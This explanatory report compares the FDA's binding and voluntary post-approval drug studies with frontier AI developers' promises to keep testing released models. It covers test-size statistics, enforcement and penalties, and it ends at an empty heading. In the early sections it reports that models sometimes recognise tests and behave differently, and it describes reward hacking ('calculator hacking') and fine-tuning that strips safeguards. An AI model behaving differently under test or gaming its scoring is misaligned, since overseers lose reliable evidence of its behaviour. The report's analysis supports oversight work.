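# Required and voluntary post-release studies of frontier AI models, compared with the FDA's rules for drugs

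## Why drugs and AI models are studied after release

Drug companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) both release products whose risks they know only in part, and both often promise to keep testing them afterwards. A post-release study is any planned test or data collection on a product that people already use. For drugs, American law separates the studies that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, can require from those that a company only agrees to carry out. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also say they will keep testing their released models. Such a promise can read like a duty, but a duty is enforceable only where an identified authority can prove a breach and impose a consequence for it.

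### What testing before release can miss

Few people take a new drug before its approval. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) examined 200 medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. The median number of people studied before approval was 1,708 for standard medicines and 438 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. Even fewer people take a new drug for a long time before its approval. Under the international guideline for drugs that patients take for years, companies should follow at least 100 people for 12 months.

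Suppose that none of these people suffers a certain harm. The clean record does not prove the harm impossible, but it does limit how common the harm can be. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains the calculation for surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death. If each patient independently runs a risk p, the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

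(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n trials with no event, the true rate may still be as high as about 3 in n. For the median standard medicine, the limit is about 1 in 570. For a harm that appears only after a year of use, the limit is 3 in 100 if 100 people were followed that long.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI model. If a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures, the failure rate may still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates a language model's expected number of failures by multiplying the number of requests by the failure rate. If users sent the released model 10 million requests a day, for example, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean an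 expected 10,000 failures a day.

The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 clean tests cannot show that. If the model failed once in a million requests, 3,000 tests would have about a 0.3% chance of finding even one failure, and users would still see about ten failures a day. To bring the upper limit down to one expected failure a day, the developer would need 30 million clean trials. Real test sets are far smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that they typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day.

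The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and 3,000 rewordings of one request would not meet the first condition. Even when both conditions roughly hold, the size of the test limits what a developer can conclude. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight test suites and judged them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If a harm occurs once in 100 attempts, requiring a model to pass 299 prompts without a failure keeps the risk of wrongly certifying it below 5%. For much rarer harms, Kaur concludes that the field should look for other kinds of evidence instead of bigger benchmarks. Skilled attacks could provide such evidence. If an attack procedure breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt would yield as much evidence as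 roughly 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts.

Developers can also use a small test to forecast risk at a larger scale. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test query was to draw out a bad answer, then extrapolated from the most dangerous queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses kinds of failure that nobody has yet seen. Its method gives a developer an upper limit on the chance that the next session will produce one, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop testing. Both methods require developers to know what real use will look like. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries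 and real queries come from the same distribution, and Li and colleagues define their guarantee for a fixed distribution.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to get round that problem in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They argue that ordinary safety tests cover too few uses and rely on prompts that testers picked for difficulty, and that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. The team instead took real conversations with an earlier model and had a newer model write the next reply. Across 60 comparisons, most of them made in retrospect, predicted rates of misbehaviour closely tracked the real ones, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

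In one forecast, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but real traffic showed 35.2, about 21 times as many. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the way its training scores answers. The researchers attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might reduce. They could measure the error only by running the same graders on real conversations after release.

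### Why the risk changes after release

A drug's composition stays the same after release, but new patients take it. Trials before approval frequently miss harms from combinations with other drugs or from variations in risk across the population, as the law professor Chris Schroeder pointed out at a drug safety workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Challenges for the FDA* (2007). AI models also gain new users after release, and the models themselves change.

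Some of the change comes from what other people build around the model. Stein and Dunlop (2024) note in *Safe beyond sale* that a model's performance may shift when someone connects it to a web browser or a calculator. A model that could only describe a cyberattack at release might later, with tools for running code, carry out parts of one. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) recommended that developers repeat their risk assessments when significant new information appears, because new techniques can raise the capabilities of a model already in use.

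Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can change it more deeply. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning on harmful examples can disable the safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the developer cannot recall the copies or make their owners install a fix. Tests on the original model are therefore weak evidence of how the altered versions behave.

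People use AI systems in ways that nobody planned for. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, cite Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, which users quickly provoked into posting abuse. They add that people adapt their behaviour to a system's answers, so its inputs change over time. Developers can foresee only some of these uses. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on prompting and connected tools.

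Developers also update their models after release. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one released model than between that model and its successor. They could not isolate the cause, partly because OpenAI had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, in the meantime. This makes a duty to test harder to draft, because a model's name does not specify exactly what must be tested, and a result from March may not describe what people are using in September.

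### Evaluation, monitoring and incident reports

AI laws often require only one kind of follow-up after release, so the terms need to be distinguished. A *post-deployment evaluation* is a planned test of a model's capabilities or safeguards. For example, six months after the release of a model trained to refuse help with chemical weapons, specialists might try to get past the refusals with whatever tools are then available. *Post-deployment monitoring* is the ongoing collection of information on how people use the model and how it behaves and fails, for instance with software that scans conversations for signs of weapons work. An *incident report* is not a study but a notice to an authority that a specified harmful or dangerous event has happened.

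Official documents use "monitoring" more loosely. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as any measurement after deployment, including evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "continuous monitoring" only for an ongoing, automated process of observing and controlling systems in use. A statute that requires "monitoring" without defining it could therefore mean a programme of repeated tests or an automatic filter. Rao and colleagues also found that validated methods are still at an early stage, which makes it harder for an authority to specify an adequate study.

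The diabetes drug rosiglitazone shows why reports of side effects cannot replace a study. A 2007 pooled analysis of trials estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, in a population where about 36 in 10,000 patients had one without taking it. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a single trial would have needed about 60,000 participants to detect an increase of that size. They write that voluntary reports from doctors and patients can reveal a rare and striking side effect, but not a common illness that takes a long time to develop. A doctor whose diabetic patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect the drug. Reports would be similarly unlikely to reveal that an AI model put subtle flaws into code slightly more often than its predecessor, because no single flaw would look like an incident.

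A duty to report incidents works only if somebody notices them. A developer that never repeats its tests can comply fully and have nothing to report. Outsiders are poorly placed to detect the incidents it misses. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) describes governments and the public as having limited visibility into how people use AI, while the companies that screen usage data have little incentive to share what they learn.

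### How American drug law came to its present divide

The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 required companies to report each year on the progress of their post-approval studies, and required the FDA to track those studies and publish an annual account, according to the FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. In 2000 the FDA issued a detailed rule and announced that it would post the status of each study online. The act covered both studies the agency could already require, such as the trials that follow accelerated approval (early approval based on indirect evidence of benefit), and studies companies had only promised. It let the public see which studies were unfinished, but gave the FDA no general power to order safety studies.

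In September 2006, companies had 1,632 open commitments to study drugs after approval, and they had not started 63% of them. A study that has not begun is not necessarily late, and the FDA classed only 109 of the studies as delayed. The average number of commitments per drug had risen from 1.5 in the 1990s to 5 by 2003 and 2004. Officials and companies often agreed on them in a hurry just before approval, and some of the resulting studies could not recruit patients or produced meaningless results. Once a drug was on sale, the FDA could withdraw its approval or try to persuade the company to act, but it had few other options. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, recommended that Congress let the FDA require studies both before and after approval, and enforce those requirements with fines, injunctions and withdrawal.

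Participants at the Institute of Medicine's workshop disagreed about whether the FDA's problem was a lack of power. The lawyer Peter Hutt argued that the agency needed money, and predicted that officials with authority to impose studies would use it whenever they feared later blame. Mary Pendergast, who had spent 20 years at the FDA, could not recall a negotiation in which she had ultimately failed to get what the agency wanted. She also said that in a single enforcement case, an investigator would have to read the correspondence, interview staff and work out whether the company or the study design was at fault, and the FDA would then have to persuade the Department of Justice to act. But Eve Slater, a former assistant secretary for health, thought the existing system was failing and needed new rules.

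Congress sided with the critics on the FDA's authority. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, signed on 27 September 2007, let the FDA require companies to conduct studies and clinical trials of serious risks. The power took effect on 25 March 2008. The FDA can use it at approval, or later if new safety information emerges, and the company must supply a timetable and report on its progress.

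The FDA divides studies and trials done after a drug's approval into two categories, according to whether the company is legally required to do them. A *postmarketing requirement* is one the company must do because a statute or regulation lets the FDA demand it. A *postmarketing commitment* is one the company agrees in writing to do, though no law requires it.

AI developers usually set out their promises in a *safety framework*, a published document that describes how the company tests for severe risks and responds to them. Several companies have voluntarily published one since 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have so far done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because most are recent and no standard external audit exists.

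## How the FDA decides between requiring a study and accepting a promise

Under *Procedures and Responsibilities for Developing Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* (2026), a manual for FDA reviewers, staff who want a company to study a drug after approval first check whether they can legally require the study. Each requirement must rest on one of four legal authorities. If the study does not fit the criteria for a requirement, reviewers should request a promise, called a commitment, only if the study would add important knowledge about the effective use of the drug.

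The FDA's guidance for companies, *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011), states that the agency intends to require a safety study whenever the legal conditions are met, so staff are not supposed to offer a commitment as a gentler version of a requirement. However, the guidance does not bind the FDA, and the statute permits the agency to require such a study but never obliges it to.

### Requirements that follow from the kind of approval

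Three of the four authorities apply because the FDA approved the drug while some evidence was still missing, even if there is no sign that the drug is dangerous.

Since December 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases before there is proof that patients benefit. It bases the approval on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that reasonably predicts a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in further trials.

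The animal efficacy rule of May 2002 covers drugs against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear substances. Exposing volunteers to these substances to test a drug would be unethical, so the FDA may approve the drug on evidence from animals. The company must then study the drug in people once that becomes feasible and ethical. This requirement is binding, but the study may be delayed indefinitely because it may have to wait until an attack or accident exposes someone. The FDA therefore lets its staff set a single deadline, for submitting the final study plan.

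The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 lets the FDA require paediatric studies when a company seeks approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or way of giving a drug. The FDA can waive the studies, for example if they are impossible or if strong evidence suggests that the drug would be unsafe in children. It can also postpone them so that adults do not have to wait for the drug, and a postponed study becomes a postmarketing requirement. For drugs already on sale whose labels lack adequate information about children, the FDA can require studies only after exhausting the voluntary ways of getting them.

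### The power to require safety studies

A drug that reached the market by the ordinary route, with adequate data on children, would escape all three of these rules. Section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main American drug statute, fills much of that gap. It contains the power that Congress gave the FDA in 2007, and it covers prescription drugs and biological products (medicines made from living organisms, such as vaccines), though not generic or non-prescription drugs. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may use this power for any of three purposes:

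- to assess a known serious risk of the drug;
- to assess signals of a serious risk;
- to identify an unexpected serious risk when available data indicate that there may be one.

A risk is serious if it could result in death, an immediate threat to life, a stay in hospital, lasting or significant disability, or a birth defect. Other harms count if a patient might need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. A signal is information about such a harm from a source such as a trial, side-effect reports or a published paper. An unexpected risk is one that the drug's label does not mention, or that is more severe, more specific or more common than the label suggests.

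The FDA can require a study under section 505(o)(3) without proof that a drug causes harm, but it needs some reason to suspect that it does. That reason can come from data about chemically or pharmacologically related drugs, so if one member of a family damages the liver, the agency can require a study of another. It cannot use the section to order a general search for harms that no data suggest. The FDA acknowledges that almost any study could be described as a study of safety, and says it does not intend to treat them all as requirements. If a company runs a surveillance study of a vaccine for which no data suggest a serious risk, for example, the study would usually be a commitment.

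In 2018, Congress widened the FDA's power to require studies as part of a law on opioid addiction. The harms that can justify a requirement now include a drug's failure to have its expected effect. The FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019), a draft revision of the earlier guidance, gives the example of a drug for a life-threatening cancer that works in patients overall but may not work in one subgroup. Patients in that subgroup would face the drug's toxicity with less prospect of benefit, so the FDA could require a trial to find out whether the drug works for them.

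### What the FDA must rule out first

Under section 505(o)(3), the FDA cannot require a study on the basis of a serious risk alone. It must also find that two sources of information it already has will not answer the question: the side-effect reports that companies must submit, and its active surveillance system, which runs ready-made queries on large collections of electronic health records and insurance claims. To require a clinical trial, it must also find that a study would not be sufficient.

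The last step depends on the legal difference between a study and a trial. In a *clinical trial*, the investigator decides whether each person receives the drug or another treatment. A *study* is any other investigation, such as one that follows patients whose doctors chose their treatment, or one that uses animals or laboratory samples. The law thus pushes the FDA towards the least demanding source of evidence that can answer the question.

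Side-effect reports work best for harms that are rare, serious and closely linked in time to starting the drug. The FDA cites Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction that few people get for other reasons. The reports are much weaker evidence when the suspected harm is a common illness, as the case of rosiglitazone and heart attacks showed. They cannot be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs, because doctors and patients report only some cases and the database does not record how many people took the drug. Publicity about a suspected risk can also cause a burst of reports even if the risk has not changed.

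To judge the surveillance system, the FDA asks whether the data identify the people who took the drug, the harm in question and a suitable comparison group. It also considers whether enough people took the drug, whether the records follow them for long enough, and whether other differences between the groups could distort the result. The agency judges the system separately for each risk, and partly by guesswork, since it may not know how many patients will take a newly approved drug. If the FDA wants more analyses than the system can run, it may consider requiring a company to do a study instead.

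To see how these steps fit together, suppose that in the trials of a new arthritis pill, five patients on the pill had heart attacks, compared with two in an equally large placebo group. The difference might be chance, but it could count as a signal of a serious risk. Side-effect reports would not show whether the pill was the cause, because many older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway. The surveillance system could find patients who took the pill and later had a heart attack. But if its data did not show who smoked, and doctors prescribed the pill more often to smokers, comparing these patients with people not on the pill would make the pill look more dangerous than it is.

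The FDA could then require the company to do a study using fuller medical records. It could demand a randomised trial only if it found that no such study would suffice, perhaps because doctors were choosing the pill for patients with weak hearts and the records did not show this.

A finding that the surveillance system is insufficient applies only to its standard tools and data. The FDA may still require a company to analyse the same underlying databases by other methods. It can also require a company to study a group of patients that the system cannot identify, while FDA staff study the general population.

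For a required study that observes patients in ordinary care, the FDA tells its staff to record their judgement of the surveillance system in a memo before the deadline for the approval decision. Staff must also give their reasons for every requirement and every commitment on a standard form. These records matter if a company objects to a requirement, which the U.S. Code allows it to appeal through the FDA's dispute procedures. The statute also reserves the decision to require a study for officials senior enough to approve a drug.

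The FDA also reasoned in its 2011 guidance that its power to require a study includes the power to specify how the company must do it and in which patients. Otherwise a company could satisfy the requirement with a study too small to detect the risk.

### Adding a requirement after approval

Once the FDA has approved a drug, it can require a study under section 505(o)(3) only if it becomes aware of *new safety information*. The U.S. Code defines this as information about a serious or unexpected serious risk that the FDA has become aware of since approving the drug. The information can come from sources such as trials, side-effect reports, published research or the surveillance system. Information about whether an existing programme to control the drug's risks is working can also qualify.

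This condition protects companies from officials who simply change their minds. It is not hard to meet, though, because the definition of new safety information includes a new analysis of existing information. If a statistician pooled the old trials of the arthritis pill in 2029 and found a pattern that nobody had noticed, the FDA could act without data from new patients. New information about how often a known risk causes harm, or how severe that harm is, also counts. When the FDA imposes a requirement after approval, its letter to the company describes the information that prompted it.

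The FDA applies the same condition to commitments that companies made before the 2007 law. Many of these would have met the law's criteria for requirements, but the FDA decided to convert them only if a study was delayed and new safety information relevant to it emerged.

### What is left for commitments

Commitments cover useful studies outside the four authorities. The FDA gives examples in its 2011 guidance. A company might develop a better test of its manufacturing quality, or study how a disease progresses in people who do not take the drug. It might run a trial to learn whether the drug keeps working over several years, or how well it works in a particular group of patients.

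The trials of effectiveness have since become harder to classify. In its 2019 draft guidance, the FDA left them out of its list of commitments and described some similar trials as possible requirements, because Congress had by then changed the law so that a drug's failure to work could count as a safety problem. The guidance was still a draft when the agency revised its staff manual in April 2026. Whether the FDA requires a trial now seems to depend on what would happen to patients if the drug failed. The agency could require a trial of an antiviral drug, because a patient with a serious infection may relapse if the drug stops working. A trial to see whether the arthritis pill relieves less pain after three years would more naturally be a commitment.

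The clearest procedural difference is that a commitment needs the company's consent, but in practice the FDA negotiates over requirements too. The company can comment on the design of each study, and it usually proposes the schedule. After these talks, the FDA sends the company the final schedule for a requirement, but asks it to agree in writing to the description and schedule of a commitment. If the two sides cannot agree on a schedule for a study under section 505(o)(3), the agency can order the company to submit one.

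For new drugs, the FDA has agreed to tell companies about likely requirements eight weeks before its target decision date, or six weeks if the drug has priority. Staff may also tell companies about likely commitments then, but only need to do so "as appropriate".

### Why a voluntary study still carries a legal duty

A company that promises a study has no legal duty to do it, but the law does require the company to report on it. This requirement is in section 506B of the drug statute, which contains the 1997 rule on annual reports for both required and promised studies. The first report on a promised study is due within a year of the drug's approval. Each report must describe the study's progress or explain why the company has failed to do it.

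Companies whose drugs have accelerated approval must report more often. Since a December 2022 amendment, they have had to submit progress reports on their required studies at least every 180 days, including how many patients they have enrolled compared with their targets. The FDA must promptly publish this information in a searchable form.

According to the FDA's *Reports on the Status of Postmarketing Study Commitments* (2006), a company must keep reporting on a study until the agency confirms in writing that the study has met its terms or is no longer feasible or useful. This duty continues even if the company no longer actively markets the drug.

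The law also makes much of this information public. Anyone may learn which company owes a study, the study's status and why the company has failed to carry it out, even if some of those details would otherwise count as commercial secrets. If a company misses the deadline for an agreed study, the FDA must announce on its website that the company did not complete it, and must also say so if it finds the company's reasons unsatisfactory. The FDA updates its public database every quarter. It also publishes an annual report in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, that includes the number of drugs whose yearly reports did not arrive on time.

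Section 506B legally requires a company to report on a study it has promised, though it does not make the company do the study. An ordinary corporate promise carries no such reporting requirement, so if a company publishes a plan to test its product and then quietly drops it, outsiders may never find out.

The FDA's public database covers studies of clinical safety, effectiveness, toxicology and how a drug acts in the body. It leaves out manufacturing commitments and studies that a company starts on its own initiative, although the company must report those studies to the FDA if they investigate a safety issue. The database shows a study's progress but not its results. Anyone who wants the study plan or the final report must ask the company or file a Freedom of Information Act request, and the FDA warns that it may refuse the request or black out parts of the documents.

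### Deadlines and status labels

Each requirement or commitment has a schedule of *milestones*, the dates by which the company should reach particular stages. The FDA normally sets one for each of these:

- submission of the final protocol, the detailed plan of the study;
- completion of the study or trial;
- submission of the final report.

Staff may add a date for a draft protocol and, for long studies, dates for interim reports. The protocol is final only after the FDA has commented on it and the company has revised it, so the date for the final protocol has to leave time for that discussion. A company that skips this review risks finishing a study that the FDA then rejects.

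The FDA gives each study one of seven status labels. Five are for open studies, meaning the company still owes something or is awaiting a decision, and two are for closed studies.

| Label | What it means | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The company has not enrolled any patients or dosed any animals, but the planned start date has not passed. | Open |
| Ongoing | The study is on or ahead of its original schedule. | Open |
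| Delayed | The study is behind its original schedule. | Open |
| Terminated | The company stopped the study early and has not submitted a final report. | Open |
| Submitted | The company has sent a final report, but the FDA has not yet given its decision. | Open |
| Fulfilled | The FDA has reviewed the final report and is satisfied that the company met the terms. | Closed |
| Released | The FDA has freed the company from the study because it is no longer feasible or would no longer be useful. | Closed |

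A study labeled "terminated" still counts as open because abandoning a study does not end the company's duty or promise to complete it. The company proposes a label in its annual report. The FDA generally reviews the report within three months and changes the label if the evidence does not support it.

The FDA uses a study's original schedule to decide whether it is delayed. The agency's 2006 guidance illustrates this with a sample report on a fictional drug, Efficacymycin. The company had promised to test the drug in about 100 people, including patients with liver problems, and to submit the results by 1 February 2001. Two ethics boards raised concerns, so the company had not enrolled anyone and had moved the date to 24 November 2001. The study still counts as delayed. Otherwise, a company could avoid the delayed label by repeatedly setting new dates.

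But the labels can make progress look better than it has been. Each phase counts separately, so a study that enrols its patients late but finishes the next phase on time loses the "delayed" label. If a study fails or the company abandons it, the FDA may release the company from its obligation and set up a redesigned study with a new schedule. The replacement can appear on time even though the original question has gone unanswered for years. The FDA also removes fulfilled and released studies from the database within a year, which makes a company's long-term record harder to reconstruct.

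### A requirement and a commitment in one letter

The FDA lists a drug's requirements and commitments in its approval letter. For the invented arthritis pill, a letter that followed the agency's rules might contain these two entries:

> Reports of side effects and the active surveillance system will not be enough to assess a signal of a serious risk of heart attack. Under section 505(o)(3), we therefore require you to conduct an observational study comparing the rate of heart attack in patients who take the drug with that in patients who take another arthritis drug. The final protocol is due in June 2027, study completion in December 2030, and the final report in June 2031. In your letter of 3 November 2026, you also agreed to conduct a clinical trial to determine whether the drug still relieves pain after three years of treatment. This commitment is subject to reporting under section 506B.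 The final protocol is due in September 2027, trial completion in March 2032, and the final report in September 2032.

The difference is in the sentences above the numbered descriptions. For the heart study, the FDA names its legal authority, the risk and the reason existing data are not enough, while for the pain trial it cites only the company's own letter. The descriptions themselves both have firm dates and begin with "Conduct", because the FDA tells its staff to start every description with a verb of this kind. A reader who saw only the descriptions could easily take the pain trial for a legal duty.

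If the company had refused to agree, the letter would not include item 2. Item 1 would still apply unless the company won an appeal. If the company later carries out neither item, it must explain both failures in its annual reports, but it can be penalized only for failing to do the heart study.

Different facts would change the wording. If the FDA wanted a randomised trial of heart attacks, it would have to add a finding that no study short of a trial could assess the risk. If it had first asked for the heart study in 2029, it would have to describe the new safety information that had emerged since approval. And if patients whose pain returned were likely to suffer serious harm, the FDA might be able to require the pain trial too.

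The public database records this distinction in a field called "Required Under", which shows the legal authority for each requirement. The field would show section 505(o)(3) for item 1 and would not appear for item 2.

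## What happens when a drug company does not do the study

Suppose the maker of the arthritis pill has not completed its heart study by December 2030. The study is required, so the company has violated section 505(o)(3) unless it can show "good cause" for the delay.

### Which excuses count

The statute leaves it to the FDA to decide what good cause means. In a draft guidance of July 2023, the FDA proposed three conditions, and said it would generally reject an excuse that failed any of them:

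- the circumstance is directly related to the missed deadline;
- it was out of the company's control;
- the company could not reasonably have anticipated it when the original timetable became final.

The FDA would probably excuse the pill's maker if a new rival drug had left too few people taking the pill for the study, or if the agency's staff had been slow to comment on the study plan. It would probably not accept that the company lacked money or that the employee responsible had left. A company that bought the drug from another firm could not use ignorance of the requirement as an excuse.

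The test applies to every milestone, so a company can be in violation years before the final report is due because it sent in the study plan late. If the FDA accepts the excuse, it holds the company to a revised timetable. The study still counts as delayed in the *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, the FDA's annual account of post-release studies, because the FDA measures delay against the original schedule. There are therefore more delayed studies than violations.

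### Warning letters and the power to stop sales

The FDA usually starts with a warning letter, which it generally posts on its website. The letter asks the company to comply voluntarily and does not commit the agency to further action. *Merck's Postmarketing Study Delays Prompt FDA To Unsheathe New Enforcement Power*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that the first such letter under the 2007 law went to Merck in February 2012. Merck was more than 20 months late with a rodent safety study of its diabetes drugs Januvia and Janumet, and the FDA told the company that both drugs were misbranded.

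The term "misbranded" covers drugs with false labels, and also drugs whose maker has violated section 505(o)(3) of the drug statute. Shipping a misbranded drug across state lines is illegal. The U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* section lets a federal court order the company to stop, and the next section sets a penalty of up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. Section 505(o)(1) also directly bars a company from shipping a drug across state lines while the company is violating a requirement to study that drug.

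By law, then, a single missed deadline can take a drug off the market, but Januvia stayed on sale. A ban would also hurt patients who depend on the drug, and the overdue study might have shown that it was safe. The more people need a drug, the harder it is for the FDA to ban it.

### What a year's default would cost

The FDA can fine the company without taking the drug away from patients. Section 303(f)(4) of the drug statute caps the fine at $250,000 per violation and $1 million for all violations handled in one proceeding. If a violation continues after the FDA has sent written notice, the company owes $250,000 for the first 30 days. The amount then doubles every 30 days, up to $1 million for any 30-day period and $10 million for the whole proceeding.

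These amounts rise with inflation. The current ones, about 51% higher, are in the eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The health department, which oversees the FDA, published its latest update in January 2026 as the *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment*. The White House budget office cancelled the next round in a memo, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, so the amounts still apply. For a company that ignored the FDA's notice for a year, the fine would grow as follows:

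| 30-day period after notice | Amount in the statute | Current amount | Running total at current amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $250,000 | $377,701 | $377,701 |
| 2nd | $500,000 | $755,402 | $1,133,103 |
| 3rd to 11th | $1,000,000 each | $1,510,803 each | $14,730,330 |
| 12th | $250,000 (limit reached) | $377,693 (limit reached) | $15,108,023 |

The limit would reduce the company's total for twelve periods from about $16.2 million to about $15.1 million. A second year of default would then add nothing unless the FDA opened another proceeding. If the FDA dealt with several overdue studies together, the same limit would cover all of them. The escalating scale also starts only when the FDA sends its notice, so earlier months of delay do not count towards it.

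A $15.1 million fine is about five and a half days' revenue for a drug with sales of $1 billion a year. If the missing trial would cost $50 million, paying the fine would be cheaper than doing the trial.

The procedure is simpler than the one Mary Pendergast described before the 2007 reform, when the FDA had to persuade the Department of Justice to bring a case. Under the U.S. Code, the agency can impose the fine itself after offering the company a hearing. It must consider the company's efforts to correct the violation, its ability to pay and its past record. The company can ask a federal appeals court to review the fine within 60 days, and the Attorney General becomes involved if the company does not pay.

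In September 2017, ten years after the FDA gained this power, an agency spokesperson confirmed that it had not fined any company for failing to follow a postmarketing requirement (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*). The spokesperson said the FDA's practice was to let companies correct the problem voluntarily before it took enforcement action. Mezher searched the agency's warning letters since 2012 and found only one about a required study, the letter to Merck. The FDA's annual report for fiscal year 2024 mentions the power to take enforcement action but gives no figures for fines or letters.

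### Withdrawing an accelerated approval

For trials that follow accelerated approval, the main sanction is the loss of that approval. The FDA can withdraw it if the company does not pursue the confirmatory trial with due diligence, or if the trial fails to confirm that patients benefit. The fines in section 303(f)(4) do not cover these trials.

This used to be very slow, as it was with Makena, a hormone injection for women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011, because fewer of the women who took it in an earlier trial gave birth before 37 weeks. Its maker then had to confirm that the drug made babies healthier.

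The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women and ended in 2018. About 11.0% of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and their babies were no healthier. In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 to withdraw the approval. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which did not take place until October 2022. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 against the drug. The FDA withdrew the approval on 6 April 2023, twelve years after granting it.

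Makena's maker carried out the required trial, but the FDA struggled to act on the result, which caused the delay after 2018. Matthew Herder, a health law scholar at Dalhousie University, heard about this problem when he interviewed 23 past and present FDA leaders for a paper in the *Milbank Quarterly*. One official told him that the agency often gets its study, but that by then the drug has "a huge and vocal constituency" (Brennan 2019, *New Research Questions FDA's Reliance on and Inability to Enforce Postmarketing Requirements*). Some of those people believe the drug works whatever the study showed, and others have money at stake. The official thought such a constituency was in some ways a bigger problem than getting the data.

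The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Enrolling patients can be harder after approval, because those who can get the drug from their own doctor have less reason to risk getting a placebo. Only about a quarter of the women in the Makena trial were in the United States, and the manufacturer argued that the results did not apply to American women at higher risk.

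The FDA must also set the conditions of the trial by the date of approval, including enrolment targets and milestones. A company now breaks the law if it fails to pursue the trial with due diligence or misses its 180-day progress reports, so the FDA can seek a court order without first trying to remove the drug.

The 2022 act also replaced the old hearing with a shorter procedure. The company gets a written explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal, and the public can comment. The FDA first used this procedure for Pepaxto, a treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The agency proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it in February 2024. But Pepaxto was an easier case than Makena because the company had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021.

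### Publicity and promised studies

The FDA cannot punish a company for abandoning a commitment. *FDA's Monitoring of Postmarketing Study Commitments* (2006), a review by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, found that officials could in practice do little more than write letters and make phone calls. These often worked, but not always. The agency had most of its influence before approval, when companies were eager to get their drugs on sale.

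After approval, the main pressure on a company to do the study is publicity. If the company gives no reason for delaying or terminating a study, the study's entry in the FDA's public database reads "An explanation of status was not provided in the annual status report."

Drug companies do seem to care about their public record on these studies. The *Postmarketing Commitments Study Final Report* (2008), a contractor's evaluation for the FDA, included interviews with 18 companies. Most of them checked the public website and worried when it was wrong. They said that doctors, patients and patient groups valued studies that were on time. Fourteen of the 18 said that stronger enforcement would not change how they approached their commitments.

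Companies have an obvious reason to say this, because they would rather not face fines. Some FDA reviewers disagreed and suspected that companies were slower because nobody could penalise them. Publicity also works only if the published information is correct. When the contractor compared the FDA's database with what the agency's reviewers said in interviews, the status of 149 of 466 commitments did not match, mostly because staff had not updated the entries.

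Herder suggests that companies often comply with FDA requirements because they plan to ask the agency to approve further uses of the same drug, not because they fear enforcement. The same motive would encourage them to keep their promises, but it would be weaker for a company with an old drug and no new applications planned.

### What the early studies found

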